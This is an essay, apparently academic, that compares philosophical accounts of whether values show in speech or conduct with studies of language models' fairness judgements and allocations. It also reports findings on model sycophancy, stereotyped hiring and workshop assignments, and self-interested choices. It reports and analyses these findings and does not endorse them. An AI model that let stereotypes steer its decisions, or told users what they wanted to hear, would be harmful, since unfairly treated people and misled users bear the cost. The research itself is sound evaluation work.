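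In a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the addiction and tries everything to overcome it. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which that is. All three take the drug, so counting how often they take it will not distinguish them.

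Frankfurt locates the difference in their desires about their own desires. A doctor might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand patients better, without wanting to act on it. A second-order volition is the further wish that a particular desire govern what one does. The unwilling addict has such a volition in favour of the desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own than the craving. The willing addict has one in favour of the craving, and the wanton has none.

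Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why second-order volitions should have this authority. They are only more desires, and a person could be as indifferent to them as the wanton is to ordinary cravings. Adding a third order would just raise the question again. Frankfurt had already answered that a decisive commitment to one desire leaves no question to ask at any higher level. Watson finds this arbitrary unless the commitment itself is what matters. In that case, people can commit directly to a course of action without forming desires about their desires.

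Watson's own account separates valuing from wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into an opponent's face while seeing nothing good in it. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. On this account the manager wants to please a friend but values equal pay. (Sen's ranking of preference orderings allows for similar conflicts.)

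Not every moral statement expresses a value. Watson describes people who were raised to think divorce is wicked and feel an aversion to it, even though they see no justification for staying married. Their aversion comes from their upbringing and goes against their own judgement. We might say the same about Huck's conscience, except that Huck cannot think of an argument against it.

Critics can object that the endorsement view makes good values too easy to acquire. On this view, Juliet values equality because she would defend it in any cool moment, whatever happens to her students' grades. Watson partly answers this objection by requiring that values have a considerable grip on what people do. Someone who was never inclined to act on a supposed value would not hold it. This requirement excludes mere talk, but only by making conduct part of the test, and it does not specify how strong the grip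 must be. Juliet would probably pass, since she sometimes makes an effort to read black students' work generously.

Indoctrination is a harder objection to answer. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson considers the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them from birth and who may wholeheartedly endorse the desires they act on. Their endorsement does not seem to make those desires their own in the way Frankfurt wanted, and Watson admits that his own account has the same problem.

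### Values as patterns of speech, feeling and conduct

The dispositional view starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's point about belief. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, and will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. If valuing works in the same way, someone who values equal pay will tend to speak up for it, notice when two payslips differ, feel uneasy about the difference, pay people equally and regret failing to. They need not do all of these every time. On this view, all of these responses count towards whether someone values equal pay, whereas on the constitutive reading only what they pay people counts.

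The three accounts judge the hard cases differently. The table below takes Huck to be sure that helping Jim is wrong, as Arpaly does.

| Person | Conduct alone | Endorsement view | Dispositional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Does not value equality | Values it but often fails to act on it | Partly values it |
| Huck | Values Jim's freedom | Values Miss Watson's property more | Mostly values Jim's freedom |
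| Unwilling addict | Values taking the drug | Values abstaining | Values abstaining, as his struggle shows |

"Partly" can be an informative answer, though it may look like a refusal to give one. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that because speech and action can conflict, belief can consist in only one of them, and not in speech. Schwitzgebel replies that not every question about a mind has a yes-or-no answer. Saying that someone is honest except about their love life is more informative than calling them honest or dishonest. Similarly, a director deciding whether to let the manager award bonuses learns more from "pays fairly except when a friend is involved" than from a verdict on whether the manager values fairness.

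Frankfurt's addicts suggest a deeper objection. A list of dispositions seems to give the unwilling addict's craving the same weight as his resistance, although he sides with the resistance. Defenders of the dispositional view can answer that taking sides is itself a pattern. The unwilling addict tries one remedy after another and feels defeated when he fails, while the wanton addict does neither. This seems right, but it means the view cannot just count dispositions, because some are reactions to others and reveal more about what the person values.

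We also risk explaining away every exception. A skater who fails to warn others because the sun is in their eyes can still believe the ice is thin. But if every failure has an excuse, we can credit anyone with any value. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make our description of the person useless for predicting what they will do. Misreading the timesheets excuses a manager's unequal split, but favouring a friend doesn't if it happens every time.

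### Regret, correction, criticism and reasons

Regret is the most familiar sign that someone has acted against a value, and it distinguishes the manager who gives in from Frankfurt's wanton. But regret is not very reliable. People can feel guilty about divorce only because of their upbringing, and Huck expects to feel just as bad whether he betrays Jim or protects him. People can also regret acting against a value they hold only weakly. Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book but stays in because it is freezing, and feels guilty about not posting it.

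Effort to do better is stronger evidence because the person has to give something up for it. The unwilling addict makes such an effort, and so does Juliet, although hers sometimes turns into condescension. Schwitzgebel adopts the idea that declaring a value partly commits a person to living up to it. If so, a gap between words and conduct doesn't immediately show that the words were false, because it also matters what the person does next. A manager who corrects next month's bonuses deserves more benefit of the doubt than the participants in Batson's experiments who ignored a coin toss and still thought well of themselves.

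The kind of criticism that changes someone's behaviour can show what went wrong. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, then drives towards it on each of the next two days. A reminder would be enough for Ben, or for a manager who had forgotten that two people contributed equally, but a manager who thinks friends deserve more would need an argument. If a manager accepts the criticism every time and carries on as before, we have reason to doubt that equal pay matters much to them.

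Sensitivity to reasons matters even when words and conduct agree. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill other people. He would like to kill Tamara, but spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He both endorses and acts on sparing her, but he does not value human life in general. To find this out, we would have to ask him why he spared her or know what he would do if she were not Jewish. For the manager, the equivalent test is whether the split changes when the contributions change and stays the same when a friend is involved. Arpaly adds that people who care about something tend to notice it, as a bird-lover notices a bird on a roof.

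By these marks, Huck's values lie in his conduct rather than his principles, because he responds to Jim as a person, and the unwilling addict's lie in what he endorses rather than what he does, because he fights the craving. The marks are mixed for Juliet. Neither speech nor conduct settles by default what a person values, so the constitutive reading is wrong about people. Conduct may still be the better evidence in a particular case, as the evidential reading holds, but we have to show this from the marks. Many of them appear in conduct, but they also include how people explain themselves, apologise and answer criticism, which a record of who received how much money leaves out.

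## What language models call fair and what they allocate

The case for treating a model's allocations as its values assumes that those allocations conflict with what the model says is fair, as a person's conduct can conflict with their words. To find such a conflict, researchers need the same model to say what is fair and to divide something that its statement covers. Some studies collect only the division, while others collect both but about different matters, so it is easy to mistake a difference between the two answers for a contradiction.

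### Producing a fair division and picking one

The simplest experiment is to tell a model to divide things fairly, without defining fairness, and see which rule it follows. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, did this with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the standard version, a model read how much each of five people valued each of 15 objects, then had to assign every object to someone without writing any reasoning. The researchers generated the values at random, and one person's values could add up to more than twice another's, so a fair division often differed from the one that maximised total welfare.

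The main measure of fairness was envy-freeness up to one good, under which Ann may envy Ben's share as long as removing a single object from it would end her envy. Such a division always exists, but a fully envy-free one may not. Suppose Ann values her own share at $20 and Ben's at $80, including a watch worth $30 to her. Without the watch, Ben's share is worth $50 to her, so she has 40 per cent of what the criterion requires. A division's score is the lowest such percentage for any two people, capped at 100.

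| Who divided the objects | Envy-freeness up to one good | Share of the highest possible total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The last row shows a standard algorithm that picks the division with the largest product of everyone's benefits. The models' divisions scored six to eight points higher on total welfare than the algorithm's but produced far more envy. The results changed little whether the prompt described people and objects, siblings and heirlooms, or teams and machines. The models' divisions were much fairer on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, so the table probably overstates the envy that ordinary users would face.

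None of this shows an inconsistency, because nobody asked the models what fairness requires. If a model takes "fairly" to mean giving each object to whoever values it most, its divisions match that meaning.

The models might also have wanted a fairer division and failed to find one. Cookson and colleagues tested this by defining envy-freeness up to one good and telling the models to achieve it. Scores improved overall but were still lower when people's total values were further apart. They then posed the same task as a purely numerical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods. This removed the pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini, though Claude still favoured a higher total value. GPT-4o and Gemini could therefore meet the criterion better than they did when dividing goods, so inability does not fully explain their earlier scores.

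Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave the same three models and Meta's Llama 3 70B smaller problems, which Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, and value the goods as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
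| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Person 1 receives good 1, Person 2 good 2 and Person 3 good 3, their benefits are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to Person 2 then brings everyone to 45, but Person 3 still envies Person 1, because good 1 would be worth 50 to Person 3. Giving the money to Person 3 instead ends the envy but makes the benefits 45, 40 and 50. The highest total, 140, requires giving Person 3 both good 1 and good 3, which leaves Person 1 with 5 at most.

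Just over 55 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o produced it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 2 per cent and the other two models never. The models rarely chose envy-freeness either, since only Gemini ever gave the money to Person 3, in 4 per cent of its answers. In another problem, without money, about a third of people chose perfect equality, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never.

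Across all the problems, however, Claude returned envy-free divisions more often than people did (51 per cent against 44). It scored poorly with 15 objects, but Hosseini and Khanna allowed models to leave goods unassigned, whereas Cookson and colleagues' models had to hand out everything. When allowed to leave goods unassigned, Claude tended to give each person one favourite good and, if necessary, discard the rest.

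The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five ready-made divisions to choose from, mostly the ones people had chosen most often, and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini usually picked the one with the highest total.

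GPT-4o and Claude pick the equal division from a menu, which is close to endorsing it, but hand out unequal shares when they produce a division themselves. This mismatch may be only a pseudo-inconsistency in Campbell's sense, because producing the equal division is harder than picking it. A model choosing from a menu only has to compare a few sets of numbers, but a model producing its own division has to search, since three people can receive three goods in 27 ways even before anyone divides the money.

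Unlike in LaPiere's case, there is independent evidence that the models found equal division difficult. Their explanations show that they often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equal benefits. They also compared numbers wrongly and misapplied definitions. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17 per cent of its answers and the others did worse. A model that was able but unwilling to divide equally should have responded better to that instruction. Showing GPT-4o and Claude a worked example helped with some problems but not others.

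For these two models, difficulty probably explains much of the gap between picking equal divisions from the menu and producing them. If so, the gap should have nearly closed in current models, which do this arithmetic easily. Gemini and Llama had no such gap, because they neither picked nor produced equal divisions. The models' menu choices weren't firm, since telling them what people had chosen changed which division each picked most often.

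### Standards for one's own share

In the experiment about pirates sharing treasure, Han and colleagues cast each model as a pirate receiving a share. They already had answers from 150 people, each of whom had judged ten divisions, and they gave every model the same 150 sequences of questions. In three of the five versions, they asked whether the pirate found its share acceptable. In the other two, they asked whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with another pirate. The versions also differed in whether the pirate could see how the others had split the rest, and whether it knew how much they valued the shares.

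The researchers counted a share as judged fair if the pirate called it acceptable or chose to keep it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison were stricter than people about shares that met only the weaker standards. The exception was DeepSeek-70B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table compares it with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested.

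| Who judged | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 1% | 4% |

In one version that offered swaps, the pirate choosing knew how every swap would affect both sides. When a swap would help both, people took it 48 per cent of the time and the models 80 to 85 per cent. When it would help the chooser but leave another pirate worse off, people took it 72 per cent of the time and four of the models at least 97 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 only 35 per cent. When it would help another pirate but leave the chooser worse off, people took it 17 per cent of the time (seven of 41 cases), Google's Gemma 3 took it 2 per cent of the time (one of 41), and six models never did. With so few cases, a model that never made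 such a swap might still make one occasionally in a larger sample.

The strict standard of fairness that the models demanded was for their own share, so their refusal to give anything up is not necessarily hypocritical. A pirate who rejects anything less than the best share and also refuses a swap that would leave it worse off is acting in its own interest both times. The swap would not make the division envy-free either, because both pirates prefer the same share and whichever one lacks it will envy the other. A rule such as maximising total welfare could call for the swap if the other pirate gained more than the first one lost, but the models had not endorsed that rule.

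Han and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. They used a separate language model to label the standard each answer relied on, and another to check the labels. When the pirate could see only its own share, 75 to 100 per cent of answers relied on proportionality. When the pirate was offered a swap and the division was not envy-free, 65 to 97 per cent considered only the pirate's own gain. When the question was whether the share was acceptable, and the pirate knew how the others valued the shares, most answers relied on envy-freeness.

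The question does affect the answer, but judging whether a share is acceptable is different from deciding whether to swap it. An employee can find a salary acceptable and still take a better one. People also judged 73 per cent of shares fair when asked about acceptability but kept only 31 per cent when offered a swap. The two measures concern different actions, so they do not match under the principle of compatibility. At most, the difference between them shows an evaluative inconsistency. Designers still have reason to be careful, because a model may reject a share as unfair when asked to assess it, yet choose solely on the basis of its own gain when asked to trade.

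### Blaming a patient and allocating a kidney

The clearest apparent conflict between judgement and allocation comes from a study of kidney allocation, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which adapted stories that Chan and colleagues had given to people in 2024. Two patients need the same kidney, and whoever does not get it will probably die within a year. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or, in some of the stories, eats badly. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They tested each configuration on every version of the story in ten separate sessions.

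In one set of stories, someone has already given a kidney to Patient A because of Patient B's habit. When asked whether Patient B was responsible for the habit, models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42. In a second set, Patient B had given up the habit and had the same prospects as Patient A, and models and people had to choose Patient A, choose Patient B or decide randomly. About 68 per cent of people chose Patient A and 3 per cent chose Patient B, while models decided randomly in 83 per cent of trials.

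Models and people gave near-identical scores in the first set of stories, but the allocations come from the second set, where their judgements also differed. Together, these results therefore don't show that models blame patients as people do but will not act on it. The second set uses a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding by Patient B's habit would be unfair | 5.61 | 3.90 |
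| Patient B was responsible for the habit | 5.38 | 5.95 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 3.89 | 5.17 |
| It is Patient B's own fault for not getting the kidney | 2.90 | 4.84 |

The first row matters most because it covers the basis on which a model might allocate the kidney. On average, the models called that basis unfair, and they mostly declined to use it, so their endorsement and allocation agree. They can consistently hold a patient responsible for smoking without moving that patient down the queue, because they rejected the idea that responsible patients should have lower priority.

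Hosseini and colleagues accept this and call the models "internally consistent". Elsewhere in the paper they describe a deficit in translating moral knowledge into action, which is hard to reconcile with internal consistency. If the models know that a patient is responsible and think this should not matter, they are not failing to act on their moral knowledge. The study shows that the models disagree morally with most of the human participants.

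The agreement between the models' words and allocations may partly come from the format. In the main experiment, a model allocated the kidney and rated the statements in a single reply, with its answers to earlier stories still in the context window, so it could make its answers agree by following the earlier ones. The researchers therefore ran every question alone in a fresh session. Random allocation fell from 83 to 64 per cent of choices, so the accumulated context accounts for only part of the pattern.

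Changing the facts of the stories gives better evidence that the ratings and choices are related. In some stories Patient B knew that the habit could damage the kidneys, and in others Patient B had no easy way to find out.

| Models' answers | Patient B knew the risk | Patient B could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit (1 to 7) | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Unfair to decide by the habit (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 6.21 |
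| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 24.2% | 7.5% |

When Patient B had less reason to know the habit was risky, models judged it more unfair to decide by the habit and decided that way less often. People's ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the habit barely changed. When Patient B knew the risk, models rated this responsibility higher than people did, but still gave Patient A the kidney in only about a quarter of trials. So the models' reluctance to penalise Patient B does not depend on a low estimate of responsibility.

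It is less clear that the models were committed to giving both patients an equal chance. Hosseini and colleagues varied the label of the third option for five of the models, which chose it in 79 per cent of trials when it was labelled "decide randomly", 74 per cent when it was labelled "flip a coin" and 59 per cent when it was labelled "decline to choose". The lower rate for "decline to choose" suggests that equal chances had some appeal of their own. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the third option every time, whatever its label, so their choices are as consistent with a wish to avoid choosing as with a belief in lotteries.

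A general reluctance to choose does not explain everything, though. Dickerson and colleagues found in 2025 that models rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in age, number of dependants or general health. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a hip surgery scenario, in which smoking does not cause the illness but makes complications more likely. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had decided randomly in every kidney trial, but it gave the hip operation to the non-smoker in 85 per cent of trials. Few models shifted like this, and the difference across all of them was not statistically significant. Haiku's choices, at least, seem to depend on whether a habit affects the outcome of treatment.

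The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In a further experiment with five configurations, the models rated Patient B highly responsible but still decided randomly in 279 trials. In 97 per cent of these trials, the model's reasoning or explanation acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The researchers identified these responses mainly by searching for keywords, and the two GPT configurations supplied explanations on request rather than their private reasoning. The result therefore shows how the models justified the choice, but is weaker evidence of what caused it.

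An individual model may still contradict itself even if the average doesn't show it. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, yet nearly all the models rated deciding by habit as unfair. If Scout shared that view, its allocations were unfair by its own standard. People were on average close to neutral about whether deciding by habit was unfair, but some of them may have been inconsistent in the same way. Finding such inconsistencies requires looking at individual answers, because a difference between models and people cannot show them.

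### General claims and particular choices

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared 24 models' broad claims about their own altruism with their specific choices. The models claimed to be 77.5 per cent altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6 per cent of the time. Andric calls this difference a "virtue signaling gap" and finds that three-quarters of the models overestimate their altruism.

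The two percentages measure different things, so the 12-point gap between them does not show that models exaggerate. For the first, models rated 15 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, such as whether they usually encourage users to do small favours for others. The average rating was 5.65, which is 77.5 per cent on a scale where 1 is 0 per cent and 7 is 100 per cent. For the second, models advised a friend in 17 situations, each with one option that favoured the friend and one that favoured someone else. They chose the option that favoured someone else 65.6 per cent of the time. A model that always chose that option but rated itself 6 out of 7 would score 83 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second, and so would appear to underestimate itself by 17 points.

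Rescaling the two measures does not change the correlation between them. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose more altruistically (r = 0.36). With only 24 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the true relation could be absent or strong. The estimate is close to the average correlation of 0.38 that Kraus found between people's attitudes and behaviour. The data are too few to support Andric's conclusion that what models say about their values does not predict what they will do.

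The study also includes a version of the Implicit Association Test. Models have no reaction times comparable to people's, so Andric had them sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The scores correlated with the altruistic choices at only 0.22, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.57. But sorting "greedy" under self-interest requires little more than knowing the word's meaning, as Andric partly concedes. In addition, 42 per cent of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little variation for predicting their choices.

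The answer options mattered more. In a pilot version, each situation also had a balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Andric removed it because the answers did not distinguish between models. In the final test, for instance, a model must choose whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Either answer misrepresents a model that would recommend donating some of it. Other situations are doubtful measures of altruism, since advising a friend to wait for help rather than swim out to a drowning stranger may simply be sensible. The results show at most an evaluative inconsistency about altruism. They provide little evidence about fairness, because the balanced option is often the one that matters there.

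Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, come closer to finding a real conflict. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, so the rates of bias they found are out of date. GPT-4 did well when asked about prejudice directly. Some questions invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, and GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98 per cent of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

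The researchers then gave the models two less direct tasks. In the first, a model had to write one of two names or group labels beside each word in a list. It scored 1, the maximum, if it gave Julia all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, and 0 if it leaned neither way. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The models leaned towards 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

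This is disturbing to read, but it is weak evidence of what a model endorses, because the instructions offered no neutral answer and a model could take them as a request for common associations. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because it might then be unable to recognise a stereotype.

The second task involved allocations. For example, a model might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white names for higher-status ones. Across the eight models, the decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations. Models refused to answer about a fifth of the time.

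Assigning Ben to the management workshop once does not contradict a rejection of prejudice, because somebody has to lead it. But if names and gender were irrelevant, Ben would get it about half the time, and rejecting prejudice should rule out a steady lean towards him across many profiles. Such a lean is a serious evaluative inconsistency, similar to that of Juliet, the professor who defends racial equality but grades black students unfairly. Aggregating decisions does not explain the inconsistency away, because the lean appears only over many decisions.

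GPT-4 leaned less towards the stereotype when it considered one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. Campbell's account could explain the difference, because rejecting an insult to women or approving one woman's plans is easier than ignoring a stereotype when there is little else to decide between two people. The models also wrote the profiles themselves, and may have given Ben management experience before choosing him to teach management. In that case, the bias entered through the profile and the assignment followed from it.

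In GPT-4, unlike in Andric's comparison of 24 models, the associations helped predict the decisions. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of a biased decision would be about 73 per cent at a score of 1. However, GPT-4 made the word associations and then the decision in the same prompt, so part of the correlation may come from the model following its own previous answer.

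Finding a literal inconsistency would require asking the model in one session whether it would let a name affect who leads the workshop, then having it assign the workshops in many fresh sessions, with the profiles fixed and only the names swapped. If the model answered no but gave Ben the management workshop more often than Julia when their profiles were the same, its assignments would contradict its answer.

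## How well a model's statements predict its choices

People's attitudes predict their behaviour much better when researchers ask about the specific act instead of a broad topic. If a model's statements relate to its choices as a person's do, asking about the specific act should improve predictions for models too. Researchers have tested this, and have also asked models to predict their own conduct, let them decline to take sides, and had them reason before replying. Few of these studies involve dividing money, so most of their evidence about fairness is indirect.

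### The basic gap

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values, including equality, loyalty and social power. They placed each value in 132 settings, such as work in India or health in Nigeria. In one task, a model rated how much it agreed with the value in that setting. In the other, it chose between two actions described in the first person, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

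The mismatch looks small or large depending on the measure. A model's statement and its choice conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 pairs of value and setting. But Shen and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which would be 1 for a perfect match and averaged between about 0.18 and 0.56. As they calculate it, the score ignores every case in which a model favoured the value in both its statement and its choice. Models favoured most values, so the score leaves out much of the agreement.

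Both measures can mislead. GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest F1 score, yet its choices matched its stated values 81 per cent of the time. Its scores imply that it chose the action rejecting a value only about 190 times in 7,392. A model that never chose such an action, whatever it had said about the value, would have matched about 79 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's stated values therefore had almost no effect on its choices, despite the high rate of agreement.

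Some of the mismatches are also doubtful. In one, a model disagreed with social power in the context of work in India, then chose an action in which a team leader makes decisions, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Someone can dislike dominating people and still think a team leader should set deadlines.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in short scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered yes to ten of 11 wordings of a question about whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute. The researchers then described someone who contributes 5 per cent less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and asked why. GPT-4.1 answered that a colleague who did this wanted to maximise his pay, but that "you" did it because performance is hard to measure. Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a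 departure from pay by contribution.

The two answers do show a double standard about motives, but neither concerns who should be paid what. Another of their examples has a similar fault. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. These answers are compatible, because accepting one death to save five people doesn't imply accepting two.

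The researcher Lydia Nottingham considers some of the prompts reasonable but objects to telling a model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose a partner. Nottingham also objects to treating a forced choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that the scenarios are hypothetical and that a model could not plausibly have thought it was really facing these choices. In their own experiments, models had to carry out the tasks they chose. That standard would exclude many studies of models' values, but it may matter less for some allocations, because a model that replies to a manager with a $60/$40 split has done all it would do in a real case.

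Gu and colleagues found less change on fairness than on most topics, though their measure may be of limited value. On fairness, the share of answers following a given principle shifted between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all topics, the shifts were about 37 and 36 points.

Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a clearer reversal when they tested eight models in mid-2024. Every model rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The human was the better predictor in half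 the trials, so a bettor who followed the evidence would have backed the human half the time. The models instead favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, in up to 70 per cent of bets. However, the models had no track record to go on when they gave their ratings, so the ratings and the bets did not concern quite the same decision.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave 47 people and ten models a standard questionnaire about ten broad values. Both groups then chose among four actions, each expressing a different value, in situations taken from Reddit posts. Stated and enacted values correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. When four of the models had to pick the action that expressed a named value, they were right 88.7 per cent of the time, so they could usually tell which value an action expressed.

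These correlations seem to show that models are inconsistent in much the way people are, but they are weak evidence. Each covers only ten values, and by the usual formula the 95 per cent interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79. They also show only whether the values that rank high in the questionnaire rank high in the choices. Psychologists usually want to know whether people who care more about something act on it more, and the models' choices were too alike for a similar comparison. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more in their choices, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

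The average person's choices also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99. Perhaps people and models were both mostly picking good advice, since an action that expresses a love of power is a poor answer to most people's problems, whatever the chooser's values.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Most of these studies pair a broad value with a particular choice, as did the early studies that made people's attitudes look useless. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a closer match helps. They gave 11 models four tasks:

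- In a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some bring rewards and others penalties.
- In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, it answers a moral dilemma, reads a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- In a test of what the researchers call honesty, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then reviews its answers and rates its confidence again.
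- In a written version of the Implicit Association Test, it sorts words in six areas where stereotypes are common.

Each model also completed two kinds of questionnaire. One covered the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, with items such as whether the model sees itself as cautious. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour and contained items about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully. The models received no instruction to behave as they had said they would.

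Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 conditions, varying the temperature, the system prompt, the version of the questionnaire and the seed, a number that controls the random draws. They then correlated the model's statements with its behaviour across those conditions. These correlations show whether a model behaves differently when it describes itself differently, whereas the correlations for people compare one person with another. The two therefore measure different things, although the numbers are similar and the researchers describe some of theirs as reaching the human level.

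The personality scales did not predict the models' behaviour. In the first three tasks, where the researchers regard behaviour as voluntary, the best average correlation for any trait was 0.07. Across all four tasks, only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the three voluntary tasks. Asking specific questions therefore helps with models as it does with people, at least when the model answers them and performs the task in the same conversation.

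The researchers also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so that the model had no record of its answers. The last two columns of the table show how far a model's statements and behaviour stayed the same between the two arrangements.

| Task | Statements with behaviour, same conversation | Statements with behaviour, separate conversations | Statements across arrangements | Behaviour across arrangements |
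|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Most individual models' statements no longer clearly predicted their choices when the two came from separate conversations. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

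Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's statements can come to match its behaviour. In what they call common-cause coupling, something lasting, such as the effects of training, shapes both. In context priming, the questionnaire and the model's answers are still in the context window and influence what it does next. Running the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations removes any priming but leaves the common cause in place.

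The results for sycophancy are consistent with priming. Models described themselves in much the same way under both arrangements, but their behaviour under one was unrelated to their behaviour under the other. The questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues observed that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as deferring to others when uncertain, tend to adopt it. Similarly, if a manager asks a model about equal pay and then has it divide a bonus in the same conversation, the model may split the bonus equally because of the question. The split would then be weak evidence of what the model does when nobody has asked.

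For honesty, a common cause better explains the correlation, since most of it remained when the model could not see its earlier answers. The researchers call this conclusion provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire were not opposites, so they could not run one of their checks. The common cause may not be the model's training. Both conversations used the same system prompt and sampling settings, so some of what they shared may have come from the prompt.

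The results for implicit bias suggest that the more firmly a model says it intends to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations are. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. They suspect that safety training has changed what models say about bias more than it has changed their associations.

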